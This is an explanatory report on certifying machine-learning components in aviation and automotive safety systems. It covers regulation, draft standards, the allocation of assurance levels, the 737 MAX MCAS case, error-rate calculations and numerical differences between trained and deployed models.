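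Notified bodies also review all but the lowest-risk medical devices in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews devices itself and recognises IEC 62304 as a standard that manufacturers can cite. It has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, mostly for medical imaging. Aviation has no comparable set of approvals, although many of these devices advise a clinician who also looks at the image.

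### The EU AI Act's separate route

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in many industries, on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight. An AI system that serves as a safety component in a regulated product can count as high-risk. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the Act applies in full to products such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, it relies mainly on each sector's own legislation to adopt the AI requirements. The maker of a runway detector will therefore deal with EASA's rules rather than a second approval under the Act.

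A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into the same group as vehicles and aircraft. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI requirements into the machinery rules. The amendment also postponed the obligations for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, and those for listed uses such as critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. Systems in service before those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly.

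The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A function that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically, provided its failure would not endanger anyone. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat detecting harmful situations and supervising another system as safety functions, but not optimising efficiency. A neural network that reduces a pump's energy use would probably fall outside the definition, while one that monitors the pump's controller for dangerous commands would fall inside it.

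### ED-324/ARP6983, the draft aviation standard

EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the American organisation SAE International formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International published the committee's first document, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which describes where existing standards fall short. The committee has since been drafting a standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

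SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA, defines the standard's basic unit, the *machine learning constituent*, as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Developers assure the constituent as a single entity. For the runway detector, it would include the code that crops and rescales each picture. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware, such as a processor that prepares the image and an accelerator that runs the network. It can also be part of a larger program.

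A conventional project follows a V shape, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. The draft joins two of these into a W. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the steps, and the runway detector shows how they fit together:

1. System engineers give the constituent its requirements and its DAL. They might require it to find the runway in 98% of images, within stated limits of distance, light and weather.
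2. The machine learning team works out what data this calls for, collects it, and divides it into sets for training, tuning and testing. It then designs and trains the model.
3. Going up the first V, the team verifies the data and the trained model against the requirements.
4. Going down the second V, engineers implement the model. DO-178C governs the software and DO-254, its counterpart for electronic hardware, governs any custom circuits. Neither document changes.
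5. Going up again, they test each item, put the items together and return the complete constituent to the system engineers.

The hand-over comes between the third and fourth steps, when the implementers receive a *model description* that specifies exactly what the trained model computes. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that checking individual items cannot confirm that the implemented model still matches the trained one. One team may crop images correctly according to its own requirements, and another may program the arithmetic correctly, but the combined result can still give different answers from the model that passed the tests. The standard therefore calls for a check after integration.

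According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network can miss some runways and still be correct in this sense. If the requirement is to detect 98% of runways, a network that misses 2% meets it, and the rest of the system has to handle those misses as a known limitation, much like the limited range of a radar. This approach fits learned functions into the existing system of standards, but it depends heavily on the 98% figure, which may not hold on an approach with unusual snow or lighting.

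The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after installation. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and any system that keeps learning in flight. The highest permitted level is DAL C, or the air-traffic equivalents, AL 3 and SWAL 2. If the hazard assessment results in a stricter level, the developer cannot use the standard. The standard also excludes human factors and information security.

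In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but it missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE does not appear to have published it since. Reports with worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so the first users may have no official examples for some months.

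Regulators might not accept the standard even after it is published. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mainly about timing, because it needs the document for its own rules. The FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that goes into the aircraft. McDermid and Rushby objected to DO-178 on similar grounds.

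The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the deployed model and show that it meets them:

- *Precision:* how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- *Behaviour:* what it does with inputs inside and outside its intended operating conditions.
- *Expected error:* a statistical estimate of its error in use.
- *Level of confidence:* a statistical measure of how good its calculated output is.
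- *Sensitivity:* how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- *Data completeness:* whether the data covers all valid inputs.

The draft also sets performance requirements, so the two positions overlap. But if the FAA keeps to this list, a company that fully complies with ED-324 could still have to do more work to get FAA approval.

### What EASA and the FAA accept in the meantime

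EASA has published its expectations in a series of concept papers, which it uses to write special conditions and certification review items for early projects. The papers' central idea is *learning assurance*, which extends development assurance to the data and the training process. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen.

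One objective asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version. Suppose a network gets 1% of 10,000 independent test images wrong. With 99% confidence, its true error rate is then no more than

0.01 + √(ln(100) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%. Sharper formulas give a smaller margin, but all of them assume that the test images represent what the camera will see in service. For this reason, EASA also has objectives about the collection, labelling and coverage of the data, and these may be harder to meet than the statistical one.

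At first, EASA will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none that contain items at DAL A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it also won't lower the level of a learned component just because it is a small part of a larger system. This could be a problem for the runway sign classifier, because the proposed design uses two level D networks inside a level C system.

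EASA has a separate scale for how much the AI does. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes level 0 as automated information processing with no link to decisions, level 1 as assistance to a person, level 2 as cooperation in which the AI can act under human oversight, and level 3 as automation with little or no human intervention. These levels do not replace DALs. A display that points out other aircraft to a pilot is level 1, but misleading information on it could be serious enough to require DAL C.

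EASA's concept paper is guidance, and the agency is now turning parts of it into rules. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, from November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. According to AVweb, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual parts of aviation. The rules EASA intends to amend include those on aircrew licensing and ground handling. Developers therefore can't yet certify a product against final rules.

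EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft goes beyond the rules by adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 applications, including operations with no person present. EASA is not offering to approve such systems now, and the first issue of ED-324 would not cover reinforcement learning either.

The FAA started with individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it prefers existing methods wherever they work, begins with low-criticality functions, and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Initial approvals are for learned AI. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies in late September 2026, so applicants still have to agree on methods with the FAA case by case. *Safety Assurance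 for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) finds continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

Practitioners disagree about how much assurance has to change for machine learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its chief adviser on machine learning, says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace told an industry panel he saw no need to reinvent assurance. The disagreement may partly reflect different applications. Ford's example was a small advisory function at level D, where neural networks are easiest to fit into DO-178C.

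The two regulators, or at least their industries, also disagree about scope. EASA's framework includes ethics, and *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, links the framework's objectives on matters such as bias and loss of skills to articles of the AI Act. The American trade association AIA argues that bias and discrimination are important but outside the job of an aviation safety regulator, and that new rules should wait until someone identifies a genuine gap. In 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to work on harmonising approvals for advanced technologies (AVweb, 2026). Without a common method, a supplier may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

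### What aviation regulators have approved

The clearest American result is an agreement with Collins about a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. An existing algorithm could already do this, but it needed much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because it was undemanding. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only DAL D. Ford said the aim was to test the certification path, which took more than a year of work with the FAA.

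Collins first gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies it to several kinds of equipment. Cofer, who co-wrote the account of this case, works for Collins. The account doesn't report that the FAA later approved a product containing the network. An approved issue paper means that the FAA has accepted a way of showing compliance, which the company still has to carry out.

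EASA's best-known project is a camera system that detects other aircraft, and it has taken much longer than its developers expected. Daedalean supplies the neural networks, and the American company Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the project at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected approval date. By June 2025 that date had moved to the end of the year, and AIN (2025) reported that the developers were seeking DAL C and that the regulators had completed two of the four audits.

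The system's design is fairly conservative. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025) in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* that the company tests the trained model on separate data and then locks it, so it never learns in flight. The system also uses radio signals from other aircraft when available. Even so, AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

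The expected date then slipped again. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said approval might come early in 2026. In January 2026 the drone maker Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and said work on civil aviation would continue. Neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have announced an approval by early December. A change of owner can delay a project, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that the regulators found a fault in the network. The two audits known to be complete would normally cover plans and development, so nothing public shows how the regulators judged the test evidence, which is what other developers most need to know.

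Another candidate was a system that warns pilots when they may run off the end of a runway. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA might approve such a system even before the traffic detector. No announcement of that approval seems to have followed either.

Approval of AI has moved faster in aviation security. SeeTrue (2026) announced European certification for AI software that looks for prohibited items in scans of cabin baggage. That scheme tests how well screening equipment finds threats and doesn't assign the software a DAL, so the certificate offers no precedent for software in an aircraft.

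### Guidance for industry and cars

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, applies the thinking of IEC 61508 to AI. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It first distinguishes between models that work inside a safety function, models that help engineers develop one, and models that sit outside it and affect it only indirectly. If engineers separate a model well enough, it may have no effect on the safety function. The report then sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but other known methods can supply the missing evidence. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III.

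This lets a developer of host software avoid the hardest case. Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot and a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when someone comes near. If the scanner and its software can prevent every relevant injury, the engineers can apply IEC 61508 to them and needn't show that the network is safe. If the network itself has to recognise people, it is part of the safety function and needs its own evidence of safety.

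The same committee areas are preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, says it covers AI within safety functions, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI used to develop safety functions. It will be a technical specification, which can contain requirements. The third part, a set of examples, was a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

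The automotive counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on data, AI-specific errors and inadequate performance, and calls for an assurance argument from developers. ISO can issue a PAS (*publicly available specification*) with less consensus than a full standard requires. Like ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 has no automatic legal force.

In May 2026 the chip-design company Synopsys obtained the first product certificate for ISO/PAS 8800 from the private assessor SGS TÜV Saar, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026). The certified product is a circuit design for MACsec, which protects data on a vehicle's Ethernet network, rather than an AI model. With MACsec, the computer that runs the obstacle detector can detect and reject a camera frame that someone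 altered on its way from the camera. Synopsys also emphasises predictable timing, because a correct frame that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

The certificate gives a car maker a reason to trust this one link in the system. Synopsys also supplies a safety analysis, an assurance argument, an assessment report and a safety manual. Such a manual normally states the conditions under which the safety claims hold, for example how the rest of the chip must respond when the circuit reports an error. The car maker has to meet those conditions, and the certificate can't show that it has.

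The certificate also doesn't cover whether a detector recognises pedestrians. It would still be valid if MACsec delivered every frame intact and on time to a detector that misclassified a child. The article lists "faster time to market" and easier safety assessment among the benefits, and both are plausible, because the car maker doesn't have to assess the circuit from scratch. But the evidence for the detector, its inference engine and the software that decides when to brake has to come from elsewhere.

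## Assigning a level to each part of the system

The amount of evidence each of those parts needs depends on its level, which engineers derive from the hazards of the whole vehicle. In aviation they follow ARP4754B, SAE International's 2023 guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-79B. Under this guideline, each function and each item gets its own development assurance level (DAL). EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines a *function* as intended behaviour, however engineers implement it, and an *item* as a bounded set of hardware or software analysed as a single unit. For example, guiding the aircraft to the runway is a function, and the inference engine is an item.

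### From a hazard to an item

For the runway detector, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the functions and ask how each could fail. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe a set of prompts for this: an output can be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong.
2. They classify each failure condition by its worst credible effect. A false runway position in fog, just before touchdown, is catastrophic.
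3. The function takes the matching level, here DAL A.
4. They draw the system's architecture and build a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces the failure condition back to the failures of individual parts.
5. From the tree they read off the *functional failure sets*. Each set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the failure condition.
6. They use these sets to give each item its level.

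If a set has only one member, that item takes the full level of the failure condition. If a set has several independent members, some of them can have a lower level, because no single mistake would cause the failure condition. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, set out the two options from the guideline's 2010 edition, which give these minimum levels:

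| Level of the failure condition | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | One member at A, the others at C | Two members at B, any others at C |
| B | One member at B, the others at D | Two members at C, any others at D |
| C | One member at C, the others at E | Two members at D, any others at E |

An item usually belongs to several sets and takes the highest level that any of them requires. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the 2023 edition keeps the general principles but moves the detailed steps to ARP4761A, the companion guideline on safety assessment. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds non-binding advice on areas that companies may need explained before they can apply them.

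Companies want the cheapest permitted combination. Sorokos and colleagues use illustrative costs of 50 for an item at level A, 40 at B and 20 at C, so a pair at A and C costs 70 and a pair at B costs 80. A real aircraft can have hundreds of thousands of possible allocations, so they built a tool that searches for a cheap one. The tool relies on the failure logic that engineers enter. If the engineers forget that two computers share a power supply, the tool will treat the computers as independent and may give both too low a level.

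### Splitting an automotive requirement

ISO 26262 has a similar method called *ASIL decomposition*. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, and give each to a different part of the car. No Magic, a vendor of modelling software, lists the permitted pairs for ASIL D and C, and the standard continues the pattern for B and A:

| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
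| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level, and QM means ordinary quality management. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the original level.

Aviation is stricter here than the car industry. A member of a catastrophic failure set can never go below DAL C, while a car maker can assign a neural network QM(D), with no ASIL requirements of its own, if a conventional function meets all of ASIL D. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) says that each of the two redundant requirements must achieve the safety goal independently, and that both keep the original ASIL if the parts are not independent enough. A radar at D(D) that backs up the obstacle detector would by itself have to find every pedestrian that matters, including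 those the network also finds.

*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose writers helped develop the standard, explains that decomposition applies to systematic failures and is not a way to lower the ASIL of hardware for random failures.

### What independence requires

Aviation distinguishes *functional independence*, which guards against mistakes in shared requirements, from *item independence*, which guards against mistakes in shared design or development. Engineers would have to check at least five things for a camera-based runway detector backed up by radio landing guidance.

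The two functions need separate requirements. If both teams follow a document that specifies magnetic north when the map uses true north, both programs will make the same error, even if each implements the document correctly. The functions also need separate designs, since a fault in a shared mathematics library could affect both. Their data must be separate too, including live inputs, such as a map or an altitude reading, and the training images for any learned component. Two networks trained on the same images may fail in the same conditions, such as a certain kind of snow.

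Shared hardware and power are easier to see on a drawing. If both functions run on one processor, a crash can stop both, and if they share an electrical supply, a blown fuse can do the same. Sorokos and colleagues also count fire and flooding, which can disable neighbouring boxes that have no electrical connection. The FAA asks applicants to pay special attention to single events that could damage more than one redundant channel.

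Anything the two functions share is a failure set with one member. A common operating system would therefore need DAL A if its failure could disable both the camera guidance and the radio guidance, even if the camera software running on it needs only DAL C. Partitioning makes this kind of sharing possible by keeping programs on one computer from disturbing each other, but the software that enforces the partitions needs the higher level.

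### The runway detector in three designs

Suppose first that the network's output goes straight to the autopilot in fog, with no other guidance. A wrong output from any part of the chain is then catastrophic on its own, so the model and all its host software need DAL A. Fenn and colleagues call this a single-channel design and think it unlikely to be acceptable for anything beyond minimal safety requirements, because engineers have no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate or show its assurance. Better software wouldn't make the design acceptable either, because US law doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, and here a camera frozen on an old picture could cause one.

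Now suppose the system only draws a symbol on a display, and regulators approve it only for clear weather. A pilot who can see the runway would notice a misplaced symbol. An assessor might rate the failure as major because it adds work at a busy moment, and every part of the chain would then need DAL C. If it added only slightly to the pilot's workload, DAL D would be enough.

In the third design, the aircraft uses both the network and conventional radio guidance to land in fog. A comparator checks the network's position against the radio signal, and the aircraft follows the radio if they disagree. A wrong position from the network does harm only if the comparator misses it or the radio guidance is wrong in a similar way. Losing the network matters only if the radio guidance is lost too. Each of these failure sets contains the network and one conventional part, so the network can take DAL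 C if the conventional parts take DAL A.

| Part | Network commands alone | Network advises a pilot who can see | Network backed by radio guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and input processing | A | C | C |
| Inference engine and accelerator driver | A | C | C |
| Operating system | A | C | A if it also runs the comparator or radio guidance, otherwise C |
| Comparator and switch | None | None | A |
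| Radio guidance | None | Not used | A |
| Autopilot or display software | A | C | A |

The inference engine's code could be identical in all three designs. Its level changes because of what surrounds it.

### When the safeguard is a pilot

The advisory design's DAL C depends on an assumption about what a pilot will notice and do. Boeing made a similar assumption about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that issued the nose-down commands in the two 737 MAX crashes.

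Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. The software lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem within a few seconds and counter it with the control column and trim switches. If the movement continued, they would follow an existing emergency procedure and cut off power to the stabiliser motor.

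A major rating requires only DAL C, and the rule against single failures doesn't apply to it. MCAS could therefore act on readings from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the rating.

After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't face the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews faced at the same time. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines and were still wrong. A US House committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more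 than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

A catastrophic rating would have required DAL A, but that alone probably wouldn't have prevented the crashes, because the software met its specification. The rating would also have banned single points of failure, which might have prevented the crashes by ruling out a design that relied on one sensor. A wrong classification can therefore do more damage by permitting an unsafe architecture than by lowering the rigour required of the software.

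The FAA's current guidance, from 2024, follows an instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. If a safety analysis relies on the crew, the applicant should verify that the system gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilot carries out the action successfully.

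That all-or-nothing treatment suits an engine-fire light better than a neural network. A runway symbol drawn forty metres off in haze looks like a correct one, and the system gives no warning. If the pilot can't see the runway well enough to notice the error, the advisory design loses its safeguard and DAL C is no longer justified.

### Could a DAL C model serve a catastrophic function?

ED-324's first issue will go no higher than DAL C, the minimum that option 1 allows for the other members of a catastrophic failure set. On paper, a learned model could therefore take part in an automatic landing in fog if an independent conventional function has DAL A. Option 2 is not available because it would require the model to meet DAL B.

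The 2010 guideline describes a main function at DAL A with a backup at DAL C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the levels, so that the AI is the main function and the backup has the higher level. But they point out that in the basic backup design, the main function has to detect its own failure and hand over, which a neural network won't do if it reports a false runway with high confidence. A separate monitor at DAL A can do this instead, although simple range checks may not be enough to tell whether the network's output is safe, and a more sophisticated monitor is harder to verify.

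EASA won't lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system, which might also rule out assigning DAL C to a model with an independent DAL A backup. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that developers must apply the full rigour of the component's assigned level, but that doesn't settle how the level is assigned. On one reading, EASA would refuse only reductions that have no architectural reason, so the model could still be assigned DAL C. On a stricter reading, the model keeps the level of the function it serves, which would be DAL A, and EASA doesn't currently accept learned components at that level. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have settled the point in a published decision.

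Even if DAL C is allowed, it doesn't limit how often the model may be wrong. In Durand and colleagues' method, the hazard analysis gives a learned function both a DAL and a maximum failure probability. Suppose the network gives a dangerously false position on one approach in 10,000, and the target for the whole system is 10⁻⁹ per approach. Together, the comparator and radio guidance must then let through no more than one in 100,000 of those errors.

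The network adds little if radio guidance at DAL A is available and good enough to land the aircraft. Without that guidance, the aircraft has no backup for landing in fog. The arrangement makes more sense if the backup can perform a simpler task than the network's, such as abandoning the approach and climbing away.

### From a hazard rate to an error rate per frame

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works out how accurate a neural network must be to meet a given hazard-rate target. The example is an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera and a neural network to find "no entry" signs as the aircraft taxis. Pai covers only the system's warning to the crew, not the automatic braking.

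Pilots remain the main safeguard, so a missing or false warning is a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Because an average flight encounters two signs, they halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai keeps that figure as the limit for each taxi operation.

Conventional fault trees leave out software errors, but Pai includes the network's errors and assigns them a probability that depends on the mix of images the network receives.

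The system considers 12 frames and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If it fails on each frame with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

P(miss) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one frame in ten could thus be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000. Dmitriev and colleagues, using a different probability formula and a threshold of five frames, had allowed misses in up to 19% of frames.

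The formula wrongly assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Under that assumption, a network that missed 2% of frames would have less than a 10⁻⁹ chance of missing a sign, which meets the figure for catastrophic failures. But the aircraft taxis at up to 15 metres per second, and the system must work from at most 85 metres away. After allowing three seconds for the pilot to react and about 20 metres for braking, the system has roughly 1.2 seconds to find the sign. Twelve frames taken in that time show nearly the same picture.

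Suppose snow covers one sign in a hundred. The network misses the snow-covered signs in every frame and all other signs in 9% of frames. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, so it meets the requirement for individual frames. But the system misses about one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive frames are correlated, but argues that the assumption that they are independent is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them. Testers must use realistic, correlated data to check all the requirements, including the limit for whole signs. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats the figure of 0.1 per frame as sufficient. Showing directly, with 99% confidence, that the system meets the limit for whole signs would take about 23,000 separate encounters with signs and no misses.

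Pai also calculates that about 26,400 independent images are needed to estimate the network's error rate closely enough. Neighbouring frames from one video wouldn't count as independent, so a few hours of filming could produce 26,400 frames but far fewer independent images.

The calculation also assumes that the camera works, nothing corrupts the images, and no other object looks like a "no entry" sign. It leaves out false alarms and misclassified signs, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

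### How much rests on independence

The same problem affects the split between a network and its backup. Critics can argue that assigning lower levels leaves the risk in place and relies on an unproven claim that the two fail independently. In the landing example, an error rate of 10⁻⁴ for the network and 10⁻⁵ for the backup gave a rate of 10⁻⁹ for both being wrong at once. If just one in a thousand of the network's errors has a cause that also defeats the backup, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high.

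Testing can't easily rule this out. To show with 95% confidence that the backup lets through fewer than one in 100,000 of the network's errors, engineers would need to see it catch about 300,000 errors without missing any. At one error per 10,000 approaches, that would take three billion approaches. A simulator can provoke errors much faster, but it will tend to include only the shared causes that its designers thought of. *ASIL Decomposition* also reports that some companies used the method in ways not fully consistent with the standard's intent.

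The objection is strongest when neither part has the full level, as with two members at DAL B or a B(D) + B(D) split, because the safety argument then relies on the two parts not failing together. The objection is weaker when one conventional part has the full level and can keep the vehicle safe by itself. The network may then be wrong quite often, and engineers mainly have to show that it can't mislead, delay or disable the conventional part. They can check much of this by tracing every wire, data path and shared requirement in the drawings and code. A radio receiver and a camera also rely on different physics, so fog that obscures the camera's view doesn't affect the receiver.

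ISO (2018) puts decomposition and the analysis of dependent failures in the same part of ISO 26262, which is now due for revision. Developers of conventional software who can't show that two parts are independent can safely develop both at the original level, though this is expensive. Developers of a learned model in a function whose failure would be catastrophic don't yet have that option.

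## Turning a trained model into code that can be assured

Whatever level a model is assigned, most of the evidence about its accuracy comes from software that is never deployed. Data scientists train and test the network on a workstation using a *training framework*, a library such as PyTorch or Keras that builds networks and adjusts their parameters. The aircraft runs different software on a different processor. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network is moved to the aircraft.

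### Why the deployed model can give different answers

The first step is usually to run an *exporter*, which translates the network from the framework's internal form into a file that other tools can read. A network is a graph of *operators*, such as matrix multiplication or image resizing, and the exporter must replace each one with an equivalent in the new format. If the two formats' resizing operators place pixels slightly differently, the exported network processes a slightly shifted image.

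Training frameworks commonly store parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), which hold about seven significant decimal digits. To save memory and time, engineers may then convert them to 16-bit numbers (FP16) or to small integers, which is called *quantisation*. This rounds each parameter to the nearest value the new format can hold. Integers can also overflow. An 8-bit signed integer covers −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 gives 127 if the program stops at the maximum and −128 if it wraps round.

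Two programs that use the same format can still disagree because of the order in which they add numbers. In FP32:

```
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) =  0
```

Near 100 million, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart. The second bracket should equal −99,999,999, but it rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, which means regrouping a sum can change its result. A simple dense layer adds its products one after another, while a graphics processor adds several groups at once and then combines the subtotals. Neither method is wrong, but their totals can differ in the last digits.

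Many processors also have a *fused multiply-add* instruction, which calculates x × y + z and rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With separate instructions, it rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02 and gets 0. With the fused instruction, it keeps the full product until the end and gets 0.0001. The compiler often decides whether to use this instruction. On some processors, the compiler also affects rounding when it moves an intermediate result from a high-precision register into memory. Recompiling unchanged source code with a different compiler setting can therefore change a network's output.

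These differences are usually tiny, but they matter close to a threshold. A monitor that accepts detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 accepts one at 0.5000001 and rejects one at 0.4999999.

### Three versions of one model

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a way to decide how much the code may differ from the trained model. They work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, and designed the method around the draft of ED-324 and EASA's concept paper.

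Turning a trained model into code that can be assured involves three versions of the model. The *training-framework model* is the network together with the software and hardware on which the data scientists tested it. The *model description* specifies what this network computes and leaves out everything needed only for training, such as the learning rate. The *target model* is the deployed program together with its processor, compiler and settings.

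Valot and colleagues calculate how much the target model can differ numerically from the trained model and still meet the accuracy requirements, then check that it stays within that limit. Engineers could instead repeat every accuracy test on the target model and correct the program whenever a result falls short, or reproduce the framework's arithmetic so exactly that every output matches to the last bit. Exact replication requires reverse-engineering a large framework, and the work is valid for only one version of it.

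The size of the difference depends partly on how much the model description specifies. They define four semantic levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Level | What the description specifies |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, with exact real numbers |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result doesn't fit in it |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and how to approximate functions such as the exponential |
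| SL3 | How a particular processor carries this out, including registers, fused instructions, rounding and the compiler's effects |

A target model that matches the training-framework model at SL3 gives identical outputs. Matching at a lower level takes less effort, but the model's accuracy must then exceed the requirement by some margin.

### A margin for numerical error

Suppose a requirement sets an upper limit *R* on some measure of error *M*. The data scientists test the trained model against a stricter limit, R − g, and keep *g* in reserve. The implementers then show that no output of the target model differs from the trained model's output by more than ε. If a difference of ε can worsen the measure by at most *g*, the target model meets the original requirement:

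M(trained) ≤ R − g and |target output − trained output| ≤ ε together imply M(target) ≤ R

The calculation is easiest when *M* is the largest error on any input. Let *y* be the correct answer, *a* the trained model's output and *b* the target model's output. Then

|b − y| = |(b − a) + (a − y)| ≤ |b − a| + |a − y|

The first term on the right is at most ε, and the second is at most *E*, the trained model's largest error. The target model's largest error is therefore at most *E* + ε, so the requirement still holds if ε ≤ *R* − *E*. In one of the helicopter models described below, the largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, which leaves about 0.45 for error introduced by the implementation. If the trained model's largest error had equaled the limit, the target model would have to match the trained model exactly.

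Other measures need their own formulas, and some have no formula. For a classifier, Valot and colleagues shift the network's scores by a range of values of ε and record how far the accuracy falls for each. For an object detector, they move the corners of each predicted box by ε in the worst direction and count how many boxes still overlap the true ones enough.

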